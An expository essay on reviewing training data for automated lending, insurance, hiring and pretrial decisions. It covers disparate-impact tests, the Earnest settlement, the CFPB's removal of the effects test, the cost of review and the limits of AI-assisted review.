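One way to check whether engine size predicts claims only because it is linked to sex is to look at men and women separately. Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women make a claim each year, whatever their height, and that men make up 80% of tall drivers and 20% of short ones. Tall drivers then have a claim rate of 9.2% and short drivers 6.8%, so height appears to predict claims. But the rate is 10% for both tall and short men, and 6% for both tall and short women. If engine size has its own link to risk, it should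 still predict claims within each sex.

FinRegLab used a version of this check, which the Federal Reserve had earlier applied to credit scores. It inferred borrowers' ethnic origin and sex from their names and addresses, then measured how well cash-flow data predicted default within each group. The data was about as predictive in every group FinRegLab could test. FinRegLab took this to suggest that cash-flow data does not create a disparate impact, the American term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group.

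That conclusion goes too far, because a feature can predict default equally well in both groups and still lead a lender to refuse far more people from one of them. In the savings example from the section on historical bias, savings predicted default identically in groups A and B, but refusing everyone without savings meant approving 80% of one group and 40% of the other. FinRegLab's check provided useful evidence that the features weren't merely stand-ins for ethnic origin or sex, but FinRegLab acknowledged that it couldn't calculate how cash-flow data had affected approval rates.

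Berg and colleagues similarly found that digital footprints were not simply proxies for age, sex or region. They expected regulators to examine how far footprints act as proxies for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to use.

### A student lender and its school default rates

The student loan company Earnest used one of the more respectable-looking kinds of alternative data in its model for refinancing graduates' loans. Until September 2017, the model included the "cohort default rate", a government statistic giving the average rate at which a college's former students default. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled a case involving Earnest, this feature was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

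A college's default rate describes how other students repaid their loans. If 3% of former students from college X default and 12% from college Y do, a model that uses these rates gives everyone from Y a worse score, including the 88% who repay. The effect on a group depends on which colleges its members attended. Suppose 100 people apply from each college, including 10 Black applicants from X and 40 from Y. The penalty for attending Y would then affect 80% of Black applicants and 40% of the others.

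The other allegations concern how Earnest built and checked its models. Staff chose features and weights that they expected to predict default. Until 2018, they could also overrule the model, with no written rules for doing so. For example, an employee might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest later designed a model partly to replicate these decisions, much as St George's had done with its selectors' grades. According to the Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

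Rejected applicants also had trouble finding out what had counted against them. American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, but Earnest's staff had to choose reasons from a list that sometimes left out education features the model used. When the true reason was missing, they picked another.

Earnest denied the allegations and made no admissions. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The announcement also lists an end to the use of the cohort default rate, though according to the settlement, Earnest had stopped using it almost eight years earlier. No court decided whether using the rate was unlawful, and the settlement doesn't report how well the rate predicted default.

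The new duties are more useful to a reviewer than the payment. Earnest must test its lending models for fairness every year and keep an inventory of the data used to train and test each one. For every application, it must keep the inputs, the prediction, the decision and any later defaults. These records would have let a reviewer check the college feature while the company was still using it.

### Insurers' data in Colorado

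A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use external data in ways that discriminate unfairly. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended detailed rules from life insurance to private car insurance and health plans. The rules cover credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchases, education, court records and, for car insurers, driving data.

Driving data looks fairer than most alternative data because it records what a driver does, but it can still reflect the driver's circumstances. An insurer that charges more for driving at night will charge a nurse on night shifts more than an office worker, even if they drive equally carefully. Night driving may well be riskier, so a reviewer would have to weigh that risk against the effect on people who have to drive at night.

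Insurers must keep an up-to-date inventory of their external data and models that states the purpose of each. They must also have a system for detecting whether these lead to unfair racial discrimination, and must correct any they find. The regulation leaves the design of the statistical tests to separate requirements. Life insurers had to have this in place by December 2024, and car and health insurers by July 2026.

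The rules also cover vendors that keep their methods secret. An insurer that buys a score remains responsible for meeting every requirement, including producing the documents that the regulator asks for, but the vendor may send those documents straight to the regulator. This lets the vendor disclose its methods to the regulator without revealing them to the insurer. The insurer's own reviewer may therefore still know very little about the score and have to rely on the regulator to examine it.

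### The end of the effects test in federal credit rules

The Massachusetts case rested partly on a federal doctrine that the CFPB has since abandoned. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the agency applies it through Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

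A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that "the Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The change is part of a wider policy under Executive Order 14281, which in April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of the Act. The law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws on housing and on age discrimination at work, which contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the agency reads as referring to the lender's intention. It argues that the records of Congress's debates, on which the 1977 test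 relied, can't override the text.

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) makes the opposing case. It argues that Congress modelled the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on a 1971 Supreme Court decision, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which had accepted the effects test in employment. It adds that regulators and courts had read the Act this way for 50 years, while Congress amended it several times without objecting. NCLC also claims that employment law uses the same wording as the credit law. This claim is weaker than the historical argument, because a federal appeals court has noted that employment law contains the phrase "otherwise adversely affect" and the credit law does not.

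The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the agency allowed too little time for comment and didn't analyse the costs adequately. In its suit, the Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. Courts have the final word on what the Act means, and appeals courts hadn't settled the question when the agency published the rule.

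Lenders still may not use a neutral feature as a deliberate proxy. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by another law firm, explains that the ban covers proxies that a lender designs or applies to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A model that reconstructs ethnic origin from a hundred harmless features falls outside the ban if nobody intended that result. The rule therefore doesn't cover the kind of proxy that alternative data makes most likely. It also gives lenders less reason to look for one, since a written finding might later serve as evidence that the lender knew about the proxy. The CFPB has indicated that lenders may continue to monitor results by group.

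Other laws still cover unintended effects. The federal Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages and other loans secured on a home. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong protections, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful there. Lenders in several states therefore have good reason to keep testing for these effects, and Husch Blackwell advises them to maintain their group comparisons and model controls.

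## Data review and the promise of automated decisions

A careful data review takes time and money, which sellers of automated decisions promise to save. The hiring platform HireVue has advertised itself as "Fast. Fair. Flexible." Upstart has said that it fully automates about three-quarters of its loan decisions and that later versions of its model "will continue to be fair". SCOR has promoted its life-insurance system, Velogica, as using "human underwriting on less than 5% of applications".

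Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) collected developers' statements for *Against Predictive Optimization* and found that developers commonly claim accuracy, fairness between groups and savings in staff time. US agencies noticed the same kind of advertising, and wrote in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that sellers often present automated systems as a way to increase efficiency and cut costs.

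In *A Survey of Fair and Responsible Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, written in partnership with the bank Capital One, Rea (2020) describes the familiar hope that a system deciding from data alone will avoid people's conscious and unconscious biases. Rea rejects this hope because biased records and developers' choices can bring those biases back.

### The argument

The conflict between data review and this promise can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

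1. Sellers offer automated decisions as fast, cheap, consistent and free of human prejudice.
2. The systems learn from records of past cases.
3. Judging whether those records are fit for use takes facts from outside the data and choices of value.
4. This work is slow, and someone has to repeat it when the data or the use changes.
5. Therefore, no organisation can keep the promise in full.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that an organisation can't know whether its system is free of prejudice if it skips the data review. The organisation must then give up some speed to gain that knowledge. Consistency isn't affected, because a program that gives the same answer to the same application does so regardless of the quality of its training data.

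When records are accurate, reviewers can easily underestimate their need for outside facts. Wang and colleagues recall a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. The records were right, but these patients did well because doctors more often sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have endangered them. Nobody could have seen this from the readmission column without knowing how the hospital treated asthma.

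Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, report a similar problem in road safety. A product owner who analysed data from vehicle fleets said that the most violent crashes destroy the equipment that records them. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most serious tenth, which by the product owner's account included 95% of the fatal accidents. Collecting data from more vehicles with the same equipment would not fill this gap.

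### Compared with people

One objection is that the argument holds automated systems to a standard that people don't meet. Human decision-makers are slow and inconsistent, and they have prejudices too. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), a British government review, found it unclear whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the human decisions they replace.

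The evidence on accuracy is much clearer. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces it back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which Illinois prisoners would break parole by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each man had. Of the prisoners Burgess's method marked as safe, 86% kept their parole, compared with 85% and 80% of those marked as safe by two prison psychiatrists. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46%, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

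Recht argues that this result follows almost from the way researchers keep score. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records and 30 of them will default. If a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* of default, the average squared error is

0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*².

The average squared error is smallest at *p* = 0.3, the group's actual rate, where it equals 0.21. A loan officer who randomly assigns 0.1 to half the applicants and 0.5 to the other half has an average squared error of 0.25. She can beat the formula only if her hunches reflect information that isn't on file. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who set out the comparison in 1954, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema nine Fridays in ten but has just broken a leg.

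In these studies, a formula predicts the recorded outcome more accurately than people do, whatever that outcome is. If the outcome column records arrests, the formula will be better at predicting arrests, but this is no evidence that arrests were the right thing to predict. The studies therefore support the claim that automated predictions are accurate, but not the claim that they are free of prejudice.

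*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a better case, arguing that prejudice can be easier to detect when an algorithm is involved in the decision. An employer accused of discrimination may lie about its reasons, or its managers may not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of an application and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also ask which data the developers used and what outcome they told the program to predict.

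They describe a case in which the algorithm could correct a human bias. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for one group than for equally able students in another, a model that knows each applicant's group can learn from college grades to adjust for the weaker letters, as with the oximeter readings. But the correction works only if the college grades are fair, so someone has to check them.

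It may also be easier and quicker to replace an algorithm than to change judges' habits. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, describe a tool that advises New York City judges on whom to release before trial. Ludwig's research centre helped to build it. On recent data, the city's previous tool would have recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. The new tool recommends it for 83.9% and 83.5%. The gap may have narrowed partly because the new tool recommends release for many more people overall.

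Results in lending are more mixed. Rea cites research in which online lenders discriminated less than face-to-face lenders in deciding whom to approve. But both charged Black and Latino borrowers 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points more interest than white borrowers, or $120 to $180 a year on a $200,000 loan. Automation seems to have reduced discrimination in approvals but not in interest rates.

The comparison with people is a good reason not to reject automation merely because it is imperfect, but it doesn't show that automated decisions will be as good as promised. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective", and they want the law to require developers to store their training data for inspection. The advantage they describe exists only if somebody inspects the data.

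### One review, many decisions

A seller could reply that a slow data review need not make decisions slow or expensive, because one review can serve thousands of decisions. Suppose a lender's loan officers cost £40 per decision, an automated system costs £1 per decision to run, and each data review costs £60,000.

| Decisions before the next review | Review cost per decision | Total cost per automated decision |
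|---|---|---|
| 500 | £120 | £121 |
| 1,500 | £40 | £41 |
| 10,000 | £6 | £7 |
| 100,000 | £0.60 | £1.60 |

Automation is cheaper if the number of decisions between reviews exceeds the cost of a review divided by the saving per decision. Here that is 60,000 ÷ 39, or about 1,540 decisions. A national bank would pass that number in days, so cost is a poor reason for it to skip data review.

The New York tool cost $2.7 million, according to news reports, which covers building the whole system and not just reviewing its data. Ludwig and colleagues round this up to $4 million to allow for officials' time. With 20,000 cases a year, that is $200 per case if the city rebuilds the tool every year, and $50 if it lasts four years. In a town with 500 cases a year, the same tool would cost $2,000 per case even if it lasted four years. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that small places might not benefit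 unless they can share a tool.

Sharing a tool saves money only if one review of its training data is valid everywhere the tool is used. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, drew on data from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Courts there may detain people as dangerous when few of them are. The health-software company Epic had a similar problem with a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling a single version for all hospitals.

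The saving also shrinks if the data change quickly. A lender that retrains its model every night on new kinds of data can't spread one review over 100,000 decisions. It could automate simple checks, such as comparing each group's share of the records with the previous day's, and call in a reviewer when the results change. Organisations can make the cost look low by never repeating the review. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although they can become ineffective within a few years.

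So the data review can take little work per decision and still delay the first one. If the lender has to wait a year to see whether a new kind of borrower repays, a larger business doesn't shorten the wait.

### What practitioners report

Interviews suggest that many practitioners know the data matter but lack the time, the authority or a clear method to examine them. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI projects across 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness in terms of data and their effect on outcomes, and 13 gave examples of fairness problems involving data quality or balance. One had found that a system built on American data often made mistakes about Black people in Ecuador.

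Teams approached fairness in widely different ways. One team discussed it when planning each stage of its work and recorded results by sex, age and region. One participant thought that a model with an accuracy above 80% was fair, confusing its average performance with its treatment of different groups. Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing product features.

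Older studies had similar findings. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2019) combined interviews with a survey of 267 practitioners. As Boufaied and colleagues summarise it, researchers concentrated on correcting algorithms, while practitioners cared more about collecting data and about auditing systems with little knowledge of users' demographic groups. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) coined the term "data cascades" for the later failures that result when organisations undervalue work on data and neglect its faults.

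In 2026 Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in the car industry. They found that such failures also occur in companies with mature development processes. Each team could explain its own part, whether a data source, a model or a set of checks, but often nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

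These samples are small, and the interviewers relied on people's own accounts of their work, so the results can't show how common any practice is. But they suggest that a faster review would not be enough by itself, because someone also needs the authority to delay a product when the review finds a fault.

### Letting AI do the review

AI can make parts of data review much faster. An agent could compare thousands of applications with the lending policy in force at the time, trace a column through three computer systems and draft a datasheet overnight. If it could also judge whether the dataset is fit for use, the premise that review is slow would be false.

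Teams already use models to look for faulty data. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues how one team checked labels in driving data. Automatic rules could miss a misplaced lane marking, and nobody had time to look at every recording. The team trained a first model on the labels and ran it over all the data. Where the model's prediction differed sharply from the recorded label, people inspected the label and corrected it before the next round of training.

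This works well for occasional mistakes, but the checking model learned from the same kind of labels it is checking. Suppose assessors of job candidates mark 5% of suitable women as unsuitable at random. A model will learn that such women have a 95% chance of a "suitable" label. Loss, the usual measure of surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Now suppose the assessors are prejudiced and mark 80% of these women as unsuitable.

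| | Assessors wrong about 5% | Assessors wrong about 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted chance of "suitable" | 95% | 20% |
| Loss for a wrong label ("unsuitable") | 3.00 | 0.22 |
| Loss for a correct label ("suitable") | 0.05 | 1.61 |

Wrong labels stand out when mistakes are random. If the decisions in a file are consistently prejudiced, however, the few fair ones look suspicious instead, and a program that automatically reversed the most surprising labels would remove them.

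A more capable model that had not learned from these assessors might recognise from the applications alone that equally qualified women had received worse ratings. But Gopinath and colleagues' participants also worried about models judging data that other models had produced, and one insisted that people must remain as a "check and balance". Another described a coding agent that behaved strangely until someone cleared corrupted information from its memory. An organisation that gives the review to agents therefore has to keep a record of what they relied on.

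Some of the remaining work doesn't depend on the reviewer's ability. If a loan officer never wrote down why she refused someone, an agent must ask her, just as a human reviewer would, and she may have forgotten. If the lender has never lent to people without savings, an agent can't look up whether they repay. Someone who can be held accountable should decide whether to charge poorer borrowers more because they default more often. An agent can set out the options and their consequences, but the lender's directors, its regulator and its customers may still disagree about which is fair. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation similarly argues that data scientists alone can't settle what is fair.

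AI can therefore make review faster, but it does less to reduce the need for outside facts and value choices. Where the evidence exists and the lender has agreed on its aims, the work might take days instead of months.

### The case against building some systems

Wang and colleagues argue that some systems should not exist even with better data. They criticise what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The program at St George's doesn't meet this definition, because it imitated past judgments. A lender that follows a reviewer's advice and changes its label from "approved" to "repaid" does meet it, because its model now predicts whether an applicant will repay.

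Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. The eight include COMPAS, HireVue, Upstart and Velogica, as well as tools for predicting child maltreatment, suicide, school dropout and medical need. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, and data review can answer some of them much more fully than others.

| Objection | Example | What data review can do |
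|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Extra tutoring won't keep a student who is leaving because she is moving to another city | Little, since this takes a test of the help itself |
| The label may not match the construct | Rearrest in place of reoffending | Compare the label with outside evidence |
| The training data may not match the place of use | Epic's sepsis model | Compare the records with local ones |
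| Many social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two features did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Find poor features, but not remove chance from people's lives |
| Groups with different outcome rates can't all have equal error rates from a calibrated score | The dispute over COMPAS | Measure the gaps, but not choose between standards |
| People need a way to contest mistakes | A Dutch system led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents | Correct some records before use |
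| People adapt to the score | Applicants fill résumés with words from the job advertisement | Identify features that are easy to fake |

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence that each objection applied to each system. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a developer must show why its system avoids these faults before using it. They offer 27 questions and say that developers without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to proceed. Critics would no longer have to prove harm one system at a time. In the abstract of the later published version, Wang and colleagues say instead that the approach fails "on its own terms", which emphasizes broken promises.

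They see little wrong with a travel agency guessing who might want a holiday, but they expect more justification when the decision has severe consequences, when a public body makes it, when people can't go elsewhere, or when it imposes a burden such as detention. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, likewise want organisations to ask whether a task is suitable for prediction before they ask how to build the model.

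The evidence for the sweeping conclusion is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random. Their partial evidence can include findings about a similar system, and all seven entries for Velogica rest on partial evidence. Wang and colleagues explain that secretive companies leave outsiders little to study. That is fair, but a lack of information is a better reason to demand disclosure than to conclude that a system has failed.

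Ludwig and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about carefully built algorithms. They estimate that New York's tool could prevent 1,000 detentions a year. At 115 days per detention and an extra $300 a day, each one prevented saves the city $34,500, so the tool would recover its $4 million cost after preventing about 116. But the estimate depends on how judges respond, and the formal evaluation was unfinished when they wrote.

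Supporters of automated decisions get their best evidence from a randomised experiment at seven American colleges, which used an algorithm to decide whether new students needed remedial classes. The algorithm increased the share of students placed directly in college-level courses by 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 13.6 in English, without lowering pass rates. It also narrowed differences between ethnic groups. The experiment measured what happened to students after the decision, so it addresses the objection that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A wrong class placement is also easier to correct than a wrong decision to jail someone.

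The experiment suggests that a developer can meet the burden of proof, and how, but it doesn't show that most developers have. Ludwig and colleagues looked for promising examples and set aside poorly designed algorithms, whereas Wang and colleagues chose widely used systems that make important decisions about people.

Organisations also have alternatives to a complex model. Wang and colleagues suggest simple written rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Rules can favour whichever groups lobby best, and few people would accept a lottery for bail. Another option is to offer help to more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) derives conditions under which this is worth more than improving the predictions. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and 60 go to people who need help. A better model that raises this to 70 helps ten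 more people. Adding 20 places with the old model would help about 12 more, if the new places go to people in need at the same rate.

### A person checking each decision

An organisation that has a member of staff approve every decision probably still needs to review its data. The checker would have to notice when faulty data had misled the system, and the evidence that people can do this is discouraging. In the hospital that used cost as a label for illness, doctors made the final choice and corrected very little of the bias.

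People, including judges, can also ignore good advice. According to Ludwig and colleagues, judges in Kentucky at first followed a tool's recommendations, releasing more low-risk defendants and detaining more high-risk ones, but later drifted back towards their old decisions. When the state replaced the tool in 2013, judges seem not to have reacted at all. In Virginia, judges often overruled a similar tool in ways that may not have helped, and researchers detected no overall change in crime or jailing.

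None of the court studies measures how often judges accept incorrect recommendations caused by faulty data, so they are only indirect evidence of over-reliance. The risk is still plausible. Recht warns that following a formula is dull work that makes people complacent, and that people who defer to it for long enough may lose the expertise needed to question it.

Even an alert checker sees one case at a time, while a fault in the data usually appears as a pattern across many. Suppose she handles 50 applications a month from each of two groups, and about half are approved. The difference between the groups' approval rates in one month would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 6 points would take about 530 applications from each group, or almost 11 months' work, and she would have to keep count of the outcomes. She also sees the same faulty records that caused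 the model's errors.

A person checking a system's decisions is most useful when she has information the system lacks, such as that an applicant's income appears twice or that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. A data review can easily miss these errors, so neither check replaces the other.

Checking every decision also gives up most of the promised saving. At ten minutes each, 100,000 decisions take nearly 16,700 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. A lender could instead have staff examine appeals, borderline cases and a random sample of the rest, and record their reasons whenever they overrule the system. The next data review will need those reasons, along with other outside facts.
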